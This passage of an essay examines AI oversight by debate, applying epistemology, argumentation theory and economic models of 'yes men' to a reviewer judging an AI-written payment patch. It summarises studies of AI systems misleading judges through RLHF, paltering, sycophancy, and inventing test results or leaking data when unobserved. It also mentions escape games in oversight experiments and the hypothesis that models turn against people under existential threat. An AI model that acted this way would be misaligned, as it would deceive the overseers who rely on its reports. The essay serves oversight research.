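Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as he is. So if the reviewer asks ten more systems about the database and nine side with the patch's author, she may be wrong to feel that the matter is settled.

He shows this with Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let H be the claim that the database prevents double refunds, and let X and Y stand for two experts' endorsements of H. The first endorsement multiplies the odds on H by P(X | H) / P(X | not H). The second multiplies them again, by

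P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when it is true, this ratio is 1 and the second endorsement adds no evidence. Suppose the reviewer starts at even odds and consults a model that is right four times in five. Its endorsement raises her confidence to 80%. A second endorsement, from an equally accurate model that makes its mistakes independently, would raise it to 94%. If the second model is instead a copy that repeats the first verdict nine times in ten, whether or not that verdict is right, her confidence stays at 80%, even with a thousand such copies.

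In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. For AI systems, developers can estimate the ratio by checking how often two models make the same mistake on questions with known answers.

There is reason to expect AI systems to make many of the same errors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' errors more correlated than people's. They discuss AI systems that do safety research, whose results somebody has to combine into one verdict on whether the next system is safe. They write that debate and similar methods may fail here because they have no good way to add up correlated evidence. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate,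 co-wrote the paper.

Copies can still be worth consulting if they reach their answers in different ways. Goldman gives the example of a second expert who ran a separate experiment, and of one who heard the first expert's reasons, looked for objections the first had never considered, and found that none of them worked. So a copy that runs its own test of the database provides better evidence than one that reads the first copy's argument and approves it.

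In a debate, two copies of a model disagree because the protocol has them compete. But if both have the same false belief about how the database locks records, neither will challenge it, and the judge will probably take it for common ground.

Credentials don't help her choose between copies either. According to Goldman, a degree shows that established experts think the holder has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic, so it is another form of agreement among experts. An AI system's closest equivalent is its test scores. These can show that a model knows a good deal about databases, but two copies of the model have the same scores.

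### Interests and track records

If one expert has a reason to lie and the other doesn't, the novice should favour the one who doesn't. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In a debate, both sides have the same interest in winning, so comparing their interests gives the judge a reason to discount both but not to favour either.

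Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole field, because then agreement among its members misleads the novice too. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar bias in AI systems trained on human approval. These systems learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch, so their remaining mistakes are mostly ones that reviewers miss. Both debaters could have this bias even if neither is trying to deceive.

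Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but a novice who can't judge an expert's answers now seems no better able to have judged the earlier ones. He replies that a claim can be esoteric at one time, meaning only experts can judge it, and exoteric at another, when novices can judge it too. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, somebody who can't repair a car can tell that it runs again after a mechanic has worked on it. An expert who gets the right answer is unlikely to have been lucky if there were thousands of possible answers.

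The reviewer could keep such a record by asking each system to predict things she will see later, such as which of next week's payments will fail. Two copies of the same model will have much the same record, so she can't use it to decide which copy is right about the database, but she can use it to judge how far to trust the model at all. The record must consist of answers the model chose for itself, because a debater whose side the researchers pick at random will be on the right side half the time, however much it knows.

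In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people use an AI's track record sensibly. Students discussed reasoning questions, many of them about physics, with GPT-4.5. In the third of four experiments, the model argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against an answer the student had got right. Students were, on average, 95% sure of these answers. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

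| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn it | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference. With feedback, it made a large difference, but a good record also made people easier to mislead. A system could be accurate wherever the judge can check and give false answers only where she can't. Four answers is a very short record, and a sensible overseer would want hundreds, but a longer record of the same kind wouldn't remove the problem, because it would still consist only of questions she could check.

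The students were also bad at telling ignorance from deceit. In the first experiment, those whose advisor had been wrong every time gave almost equal ratings to the explanations that it was mistaken (5.7 out of 7) and that somebody had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). The second explanation was correct, since the researchers had given it that instruction. An overseer needs to know the difference because a model that only lacks knowledge of databases may be safe to use on something else.

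### Questions to put to an expert

Douglas Walton, who helped to develop commitment stores, asked what a listener should do when she can't check an expert's reasoning. In *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997), he treats "an expert says so" as a reasonable argument until somebody raises a doubt the expert can't answer. He gives six critical questions for finding such doubts. The table applies them to the claim about the database.

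| Walton's question | What the reviewer might ask |
|---|---|
| How credible is the source as an expert? | How does this model do on database questions with known answers? |
| Is it an expert in the right field? | Does a model that writes good payment code also know how databases handle simultaneous requests? |
| What exactly did it say? | Does the database always prevent double refunds, or only under its usual settings? |
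| Is it personally trustworthy? | Does it gain anything if she believes it? |
| Do other experts agree? | What does a model from another developer say? |
| What evidence does it have? | Which page of the database's manual says so, or which test shows it? |

These questions largely overlap with Goldman's signs, but two of them, about the exact claim and the evidence, concern the argument itself. These two are the most useful to the reviewer because they can turn an esoteric claim into one she can check. A debate opponent can also ask them for her, and a knowledgeable one will notice that the problem is with "usual settings". The question about other experts is of little use if she puts it to another copy.

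### Trust before argument

Mercier and Sperber hold that arguments let people persuade listeners who don't trust them. Catarina Dutilh Novaes argues in *The Role of Trust in Argumentation* (2020) that listeners need some trust in the source before they will engage with an argument. Engaging takes effort and carries a risk of error, so a listener first decides whether the source deserves her attention. Someone who distrusts the health authorities may never weigh their case for a vaccine, however good it is.

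An overseer has at least agreed to listen. But she can't read all of a 6,000-line patch closely, and if she already distrusts the critic, she may not spend twenty minutes on its point about the database.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that too much trust is the more likely problem. Participants' trust in the model started high and fell only when feedback showed that the model was wrong, even though the instructions warned that it might sometimes be wrong. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the model only after they had seen it perform well. In the last experiment, AI advisors persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisors.

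### Does the truth have an advantage?

If true claims were much easier to argue for than false ones, the judge's lack of knowledge would matter less. Jones and colleagues found such an advantage only where people were already very confident. On the first question participants discussed, which they had typically answered with over 90% confidence, the model changed their minds 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. On questions where participants had little confidence, the rates in the first experiment were 76% for true answers and 82% for false ones, and the difference was not significant.

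This is probably because people catch a bad argument by comparing it with something they know. If so, a novice is least able to catch bad arguments on the subjects she knows least about, which are also the ones where she most needs to catch them.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested whether a rule against false statements helps. The researchers had a model argue for or against conspiracy theories, and in one study they told it to use only accurate information. Under this rule, the model raised belief when arguing for a conspiracy much less than it lowered belief when arguing against one. The rule made it less persuasive for conspiracies partly because in some conversations it didn't really make the case. When it did, it still had 64% of the effect it had without the rule, apparently by paltering (misleading people with true statements),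 for instance by leaving out context.

Nobody argued against the model in any of these conversations, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. An opponent who argued as well as the model could have supplied the missing context.

### When one advocate is better than the other

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much a difference in skill between advocates affects the verdict. They took 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the appeal judges had disagreed, so a competent lawyer could defend either side. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of every case. In each trial, a judge model read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different models, and decided the case. The researchers tested 20 versions of judge models in about 24,000 trials.

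The stronger advocate in a pairing won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so each would have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. The strongest advocate beat the weakest at least 63% of the time, and over 90% of the time with one judge.

A better advocate may make better legal points, and a judge ought to respond to those. To see how much this mattered, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments the real lawyers had used. If the weaker models had been losing for lack of good points, this should have closed much of the gap. It narrowed the gap slightly for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates to compare pairs of arguments. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models had. The judge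 models also consistently put GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are not a reliable standard. Even so, the judge models were probably responding in part to something other than legal quality.

A judge who resists good advocates isn't necessarily a good judge. GPT-5-nano, set to minimal reasoning, was the least persuadable of the 20 judges. But it changed its verdict in 58% of trials when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties, and in 82% when given only an argument against its earlier verdict. It seems to have resisted better advocates because it couldn't distinguish them from worse ones. GPT-5.1 switched less than 20% of the time after a one-sided argument, presumably because it could compare the argument with its own assessment of the case.

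In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle points out that a persuadable judge favours whoever can afford the best advocate. Argumentation theorists have an old answer to this problem: give the weaker party some help. Goodnight (2006), in *The Duties Of Advocacy*, describes an advocate as somebody who speaks for a person who lacks the standing or resources to speak alone. He thinks theories built around free and equal discussion partners miss what an advocate has to do. The advocate joins a dispute that has already begun, has to justify taking part, and faces an opponent who has no reason to be open with him.

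Goodnight separates two kinds of inequality. A disparity of standing exists when some people have no right to be heard, as women had none in politics before they won the vote. The remedy is to give them that right. Even then, an asymmetry can remain in which one side never has to prove anything and the other can never prove enough. Goodnight doesn't consider it unreasonable that experts know more than their clients, since trusting an expert can save the client a lot of time. But he thinks the relationship needs rules, such as informed consent in medicine.

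In an AI debate, the judge is the one who needs this help. She has all the formal standing and can reward or retrain the debaters, but neither of them represents her. Each debater owes her roughly what a doctor owes a patient, an explanation she can use of what might go wrong and how likely it is. Designers could write that duty into the protocol. They could also give her an adviser of her own, but then she would have a third expert to assess.

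### Equal debaters, unequal judge

If one model plays both sides, neither debater should have much of an advantage in skill. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a judge picks the right side 60% of the time when the debaters are equally good. If one debater becomes 200 points better on the Elo scale, its odds of winning are multiplied by about 3.2. The judge is then right 83% of the time when the better debater has the true answer and 32% of the time when it has the false one.

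If the better debater is equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer, the judge is right about 57% of the time. Matching the debaters in skill makes her verdicts depend far less on who argues for the truth, but it raises her average only from 57% to 60%. Matching helps much more if the better debater would usually be the dishonest one. It doesn't get her above 60% in either case, because that figure depends on how well she can tell a true case from a false one when the debaters argue equally well.

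Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured both inequalities. They had models of different strengths play games in which one side tries to get past an overseer, and rated each model's general ability using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. In their version of debate, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds and a third judged them. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. Engels and colleagues expected the result for debaters because the two work against each other. On one of the other three question sets, ability made little difference for either debaters or judges.

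Engels and colleagues then used these trends to project outcomes for a system 400 points above its overseer, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one that then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so four steps that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed only about 66% of the time.

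| Game | What the overseer must do | Projected success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help the other villagers find a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge gains almost nothing from the debate, because a coin toss would score 50%. Debate still looks by far the safest of the games because random play would almost never win the others. The projections extend straight lines fitted to models that are now old, so the exact figures matter less than debate's overall decline toward 50% as the gap widens.

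Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters oppose each other. They note that advanced systems might instead work together to deceive the judge. Two copies of one model might do this more easily than two different models, since each copy can predict what the other will do.

Debate was originally meant to give the judge something they could check themselves, not to have them pick the better expert. In Goldman's terms, the debaters who counted prime numbers turned an esoteric question about a total into an exoteric one about a single number. The critic of the payment patch can do the same by writing a short program that sends two refunds at once. If the shop pays out twice, the reviewer can confirm the bug without having to judge any claims about databases.

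This works only if the dispute comes down to something the judge can assess. Bowkis and colleagues think the case for trusting a system much more capable than people may rest on arguments that no person can follow. A second system of equal ability could dispute such an argument at every step, and the judge would still have no way to tell which system was right.

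## Arguers under their judge's power

The reviewer knows less about databases than the system that wrote the payment patch, but she can reject its work, and the company can retrain it on her verdicts or shut it down. The system has no such power over her. Among people, this kind of inequality is a familiar threat to honest discussion, because employees may tell their boss what the boss wants to hear. But oversight requires it, since a judge who couldn't reject or correct a system wouldn't be overseeing it.

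### What a discussion needs besides rules

People can follow the ten rules of critical discussion only if they have the right attitudes and are in the right circumstances. *Reconstructing Argumentative Discourse* (van Eemeren, Grootendorst, Jackson and Jacobs, 1993) discusses these higher-order conditions, and *Subjectivity and Governance in Procedural Theories of Argument* (Hicks, 1997) examines them in detail.

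Second-order conditions concern the arguers. They must be willing to state their opinions, listen to other people's, and give up any of their own that fail under criticism. They must be able to reason validly and weigh several lines of argument against one another. They should also be disinterested, meaning they will accept any outcome of the discussion. Third-order conditions concern the society around them, which must leave people free to dissent.

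The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described a similar ideal, which he at first called the ideal speech situation. In it, anyone able to speak may take part, make or question any claim, and express any attitude, desire or need, without internal or external coercion. Habermas also distinguishes communicative action, which aims at mutual understanding, from strategic action, in which a speaker picks the best means to an end already chosen. By that standard, an AI debater that argues to win is acting strategically.

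| Condition | In oversight by argument |
|---|---|
| Arguers say what they think. | Some protocols assign the side, and training rewards saying what wins. |
| They give up claims that fail. | In debate, a system that changes its answer loses. |
| They can reason validly and weigh several arguments. | Capable models often can. |
| They have no stake in the outcome. | The reward gives them one. |
| Anyone may join in. | The designers choose the speakers. |
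| Anyone may raise or question any claim. | The designers fix the question, the number of turns and sometimes the number of words. |
| Nobody argues under coercion. | A bad verdict can lead to retraining or shutdown. |

Only the condition on reasoning ability is more or less met. The stake, the fixed agenda and the pressure are deliberate, because the judge uses them to steer the system. A judge who uses a verdict once, and never for training, applies less pressure, but most systems she might question have already been trained with rewards for human approval.

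Even if pressure cannot wrong an AI system, freedom from coercion has a practical purpose for any speaker whose behaviour responds to rewards. Someone who agrees under threat might have agreed whatever the claim's merits, so their agreement is no evidence that the claim has survived criticism.

Hicks defends the higher-order conditions against the objection that no real people meet them. He suggests that people needn't start with the right attitudes, because taking part in critical discussion may make them more tolerant and more willing to test their own views. He calls this the self-transformation thesis, after the political theorist Mark Warren. Debate training seems to have the opposite effect, at least on critics, since the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained became less willing to concede with practice.

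### Ideals that hide inequality

Some philosophers object to the ideals themselves. In 1983 Janice Moulton criticised what she called the Adversary Method, the habit of treating philosophy as a contest between people defending opposing claims. She argued that it limits discussion to questions with clearly defined opponents, pushes people towards extreme positions, and leads them to attack single elements of a view without asking whether the question was well framed. A debate about whether the patch stops double charging has this last weakness. Neither debater can win by asking whether the shop should store card numbers at all, so the question never comes up.

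Hundleby (2021), in *"Argument and Social Justice" and "Reasoning for Change"*, traces the dispute that followed. Trudy Govier replied that argument needs only a minimal opposition between positions, and that name-calling, hostility and misrepresentation are extras. AI debate is designed to need only that minimal opposition, but the critics in Kenton's experiments still used the extras when these worked on the judge.

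Patrick Bondy introduced the idea of argumentative injustice in 2010 to describe cases where a speaker's social identity undermines their part in a discussion. Hundleby describes Sylvia Burrow's example of women in philosophy, whose arguments lose credit whether they argue combatively or cooperatively. Bondy recommends "metadistrust", being sceptical of one's own judgments about whom to trust. An overseer could practise it by hiding which system wrote which argument and checking whether her verdicts change.

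Jaggar and Tobin (2013), in *Situating Moral Justification*, make a broader criticism of discourse ethics, the moral theory that Habermas built on his ideal. They propose four tests for any method of settling moral disputes. The people involved must be able to use the method and must find it plausible that its conclusions have moral authority. The method must also not rely on abuse of power or vulnerability, and must recommend things those people can do. Jaggar and Tobin conclude that discourse ethics fails these tests where people are culturally diverse and socially unequal, and is easily used to rationalise the moral claims of the powerful.

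Their examples of abuse include presenting evidence selectively, ridicule, mystification, refusing to understand, and insisting on a style of argument that the other side is bad at. In oversight, both the AI system and its judge can do these things. The system can mystify the judge with an obfuscated argument. The judge can refuse to understand an objection that would delay a launch, and the company can then point to the transcript as proof that it heard both sides.

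The customers have no part in the argument, though they bear the loss if the patch stops refunds to gift cards. Two AI systems do all the arguing, and their only listener works for the shop. Leaving the customers out is a more serious failure for questions of value, such as what counts as a fair refund, than for the question of whether a program works.

### Replies to the critics

Defenders of the ideal answer that it gives people a standard for criticising actual discussions. Feteris (1997), in *Commentary on Hicks*, agrees that the higher-order conditions are necessary for a critical discussion and thinks argumentation theory could be an important tool for criticising debates in politics and law. She adds that such theories express an idea of rationality and don't claim to serve a particular political goal. *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice* points to the alternative to this ideal,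 in which the most powerful people get their way or coerce others.

The list of conditions helps designers of oversight see what to repair, because each unmet condition suggests what will go wrong. A stake in the verdict makes an arguer say whatever will win, a fixed agenda keeps some questions out, and fear of the judge leads arguers to agree.

Human institutions repair some of this. A student has a lot at stake in an examination and no power over the examiner, but examinations still work tolerably well because the rules bind the examiner too. She may have to mark to published criteria without seeing names, and a second marker or an appeals board may be able to overrule her. Jaggar and Tobin also accept that hierarchies can serve legitimate purposes in medicine, education and government. On their account, officials abuse power when they use it for unauthorised purposes. A reviewer would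 therefore abuse her power by dismissing a critic because she wants to go home, but not by rejecting a patch because it looks unsafe.

These protections work best when a question has a known answer. If an essay question has no agreed answer and the students know the examiner's views, hiding their names won't stop them from repeating those views.

### Why subordinates agree

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains why even a boss who wants the truth may end up paying for agreement. The boss wants her worker to put effort into finding something out, but if nobody will ever learn the right answer, she can only compare his report with her own opinion. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic model this way, with the boss and the worker each estimating some number.

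In a simpler version with invented numbers, the payment patch is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The system can run a test that is right 90% of the time. The reviewer has a hunch that is right 70% of the time, and its errors are independent of the test's. She will never find out whether the patch is safe, so she rewards the system when its report matches her hunch.

If the system knows nothing about her hunch, an honest report of the test matches it when both are right or both are wrong:

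0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

A random guess would match only half the time, so the reward gives the system a reason to run the test and report the result. That incentive changes once the system can guess what she thinks.

| What the system knows about her hunch | Its best report | Chance of reward | Chance the report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The test result | 66% | 90% |
| A clue that is right 80% of the time | What the clue suggests | 80% | 62% |
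| The hunch itself | The hunch | 100% | 70% |

Once a clue is right more than 66% of the time, it beats the test, and the system has no reason to run the test. An imperfect clue does the most damage because the report is then less accurate than the reviewer's own hunch but still agrees with her 80% of the time, so she is likely to take it as confirmation.

*Why Yes Men* concludes that such a boss should hide her opinion for as long as possible. It suggests that real bosses tend to do the opposite because they want to display dominance, or because their own bosses judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. An overseer can easily keep her hunch out of a conversation, but it is harder to keep out of training, because thousands of verdicts reveal what judges tend to believe even if no judge ever says so.

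Conformity can also be partial. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos (2016), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, model a manager who favours workers with opinions like hers, and a worker who finds it costly to misstate his own. The worker does best to report a weighted average:

reported opinion = (*k* × manager's opinion + *h* × his own opinion) / (*k* + *h*).

*k* rises with the manager's influence over the worker's pay and falls with the penalty the firm imposes on her for favouritism, while *h* rises with how burdensome he finds the effort he puts into his work. If the worker puts a risk at 20%, the manager puts it at 80%, and *h* is twice *k*, he reports 40%. This report is harder to recognise as flattery than plain agreement, because he still seems to disagree with her.

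Economists disagree about whether a firm can avoid the problem. Prendergast found that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can make a worker both work hard and report truthfully. For AI systems, the equivalent of giving up incentive pay is to use the judge's verdicts to accept or reject work but never to train the system.

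### Checking only the surprises

The reviewer might try to fix this by checking some reports herself. Suppose the system has access to her hunch and its test contradicts it. With the numbers above, the test is right in 79% of such cases. If she checked every report and rewarded the true ones, the system would earn the most reward on average by reporting the test result. If she checks reports at random and rewards agreement with her hunch on the rest, she has to check about 63% of all reports before reporting the test result earns more than agreeing with her.

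If she checks only the reports that surprise her, honesty never earns more than agreeing with her, even if she checks all of those. Agreeing always earns the reward, while contradicting her earns it 79% of the time.

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, reach a related result with a model that includes no reward for agreement. In it, a company wants users to believe its AI system is as reliable on their subject as on the subjects in its advertising, when it is actually less reliable. Suppose a user expects 10 failed payments in a thousand, and the system's best estimate is 16. An answer of 13 would be sycophantic because it shifts the estimate toward the user's expectation, while an answer of 19 would be an exaggeration because it shifts the estimate further away.

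If the user checks all answers equally often, the company does best to have the system exaggerate. A more accurate system would trust its evidence more and depart further from what she expected, so answers far from her expectations make the system look accurate. If she checks surprising answers much more often than unsurprising ones, sycophancy becomes the best policy for some answers. No pattern of checking makes truthful reporting the best policy in this model. Checking at random therefore removes one reason to flatter her but doesn't make the answers honest.

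Cheng and Reshidi offer a theory and don't measure how people check. But the habit they describe is natural, and it is similar to Mercier's observation that people are most demanding when they disagree with a conclusion.

### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what models learn from rewards based on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained small language models on two tasks. One was to answer a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often words) and argue for the answer. The other was to write a program. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

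For the reading task, the researchers used two rewards. One imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other imitated the general preferences of Chatbot Arena visitors. For programs, they had too few human judgments to train on, so they imitated what their judges did. In a pilot study, the judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for the problem.

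| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' errors, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

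The models' accuracy barely improved on either task. When defending wrong answers, they learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to make arguments that were coherent but untrue. Their programs passed the judges' tests but failed on other inputs, and became harder to read. If the payment system learned the same way, it would learn which two refunds reviewers usually try.

This behaviour was harder to detect because no developer had asked for it. Wen and colleagues tried to detect it with a method that reads a model's internal activity. The method did no better than chance, although it almost perfectly detects a model that researchers have deliberately trained to write flawed code.

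The models were small and are now old, and the judges had no critic to help them, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a current system under debate. The direction of the effect fits the yes-man model, although the judges had expressed no opinion for the models to echo, and the models had instead learned how people check.

Other researchers measure agreement with an opinion the user has expressed. *Pander Score* (2026) calls this epistemic sycophancy and defines it as support for a factual claim that shifts with the user's apparent stance more than any new evidence from the user would justify. The definition allows for new evidence because a system should change its answer when it learns something new, but not merely because the reviewer sounds worried.

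Models often fail to make this distinction. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a user simply stated a wrong belief, as in "I believe the answer is X". Models from seven families agreed 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Cheng and Reshidi review work from 2026 that found sycophancy across current models and showed that users trust and prefer sycophantic models even though these harm their judgment. In another study they review, models adopted a wrong answer from a self-described expert more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. An overseer should therefore measure sycophancy on the kind of question she will ask.

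The yes-man model explains part of this. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of one of Anthropic's human-ratings datasets, which found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. But Cheng and Reshidi also mention evidence that sycophancy grows as models get larger and as developers train them to follow instructions.

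*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* suggests that the same power relationship leads models to flatter people in ordinary conversation and to act against them when facing a threat to their existence. If this hypothesis is right, putting more pressure on a system could make it more agreeable up to a point and less safe beyond it.

### Speakers with no institutions behind them

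People work under powerful bosses every day without constantly lying to them. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues say in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate work to other people but do not constrain AI systems. A human contractor who hid a fault in the payment software could damage her reputation, lose her next job or be sued, and she might be ashamed to face her colleagues, but the AI system has no career to lose and the shop can't sue it.

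Voudouris and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Irving, conclude that much of the work is in improving human supervision. They name five weaknesses in it: biased judgment, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check the work. Institutions also help people with some of these, for example by dividing a job among specialists.

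In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) argues that chatbots aren't full participants in discourse. According to Habermas, a speaker implicitly claims that what she says is true, that it is appropriate for her to say it, and that she means it. These claims rest on her relations to the natural world, other people and her own inner life. Monti thinks chatbots lack all three relations and only reproduce the claims that people made in the training text. A chatbot also can't revise the rules it works under. If its developers ban a word, it can't contest the ban and get it changed, as a member of a community might.

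His argument about truth is weaker for an AI agent that can act. If the payment system sends a refund and reports the result, its claim rests on something it observed, even if it has no experience of the world in Habermas's sense. His argument about rules is harder to answer, because a system can object to an instruction but has no standing to change it.

If Monti is right, a judge shouldn't treat a chatbot's agreement as consent or as another vote for a moral view. She can still use any argument she can check, since checking it doesn't depend on who offered it. Dismissing the system's argument out of bias might also wrong nobody, though the shop could still miss a good warning.

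### Substitutes for shared norms

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewards can't put the missing norms into a system. Under a norm against fraud, profit is no reason to commit it. A reward can only penalize fraud, and a big enough gain outweighs any penalty. Suppose a system loses 10 points in training for inventing a test result, but judges notice only half of the invented results. The expected penalty is 5 points, so a system that earns 6 by finishing its task scores higher on average if it invents the result. If it can tell which results the judges will check, it can avoid the penalty altogether.

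Baum and colleagues give the example of an email agent that must keep private messages confidential but can rescue a stalled deal by leaking one. Whenever a leak goes unnoticed during training, an agent that leaks only when it can get away with it receives more reward than one that never leaks. They conclude that training favours the first agent, and favours it more strongly the more it rewards finished tasks.

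They accept that something like a real constraint might emerge inside a model, and that their argument about prices doesn't cover training on documents that explain the norms. They reply that no behavioural test could confirm such a constraint, since a test can't show how a system behaves when nobody is observing it. Tests of people have the same limit, but people work inside the institutions that Voudouris and colleagues describe.

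Baum and colleagues therefore want to remove the option of breaking the most important norms. Firms already do this with access controls, separation of duties (so that nobody both makes a payment and approves it) and dual control (so that an action needs two people). For the patch, the shop could run the tests on a computer the system cannot write to and send the results straight to the reviewer, so that the system couldn't invent a result even if it would gain from doing so.

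This works for norms that designers can specify in advance and a machine can enforce. Flattery and omission are harder to block because the system can do both using only ordinary sentences. Baum and colleagues similarly point out that a firm can take away an employee's access to a file but not her ability to repeat what she has read.

To get a system to follow those norms, designers have to change what it gains. Baum and colleagues suggest reducing the pressure to finish a task no matter what, and one way to do this is to reward an honest report that the task is impossible. The reviewer could likewise give credit for "I couldn't test this with gift cards". Some of that credit would go to systems that hadn't tried, so she would need to check a sample of these admissions too.

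The shop can also supervise the reviewer. In Rusinowska and Vergopoulos's model, the firm observes the worker's performance itself and cuts the manager's pay when her report differs from what it observed. This penalty reduces both her favouritism and the worker's flattery. Similarly, a second reviewer could judge a random sample of patches without seeing the first verdict. The sample has to include patches that the first reviewer approved without surprise, because flattery would have worked on those.

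MacLeod, Valle Lara and Zehnder (2020), in *Worker Empowerment and Subjective Evaluation*, suggest that organisations may benefit from tolerating conflict, because coordinated conflict can help enforce informal agreements. Their experiments involved people, who can make trouble for an unfair boss. An AI system would instead need a formal right of appeal, such as a way to send a rejected warning to a second judge whose verdict doesn't affect the system's reward. If the verdict did affect its reward, the system would have a reason to learn what the second judge, like the first, wants to hear.
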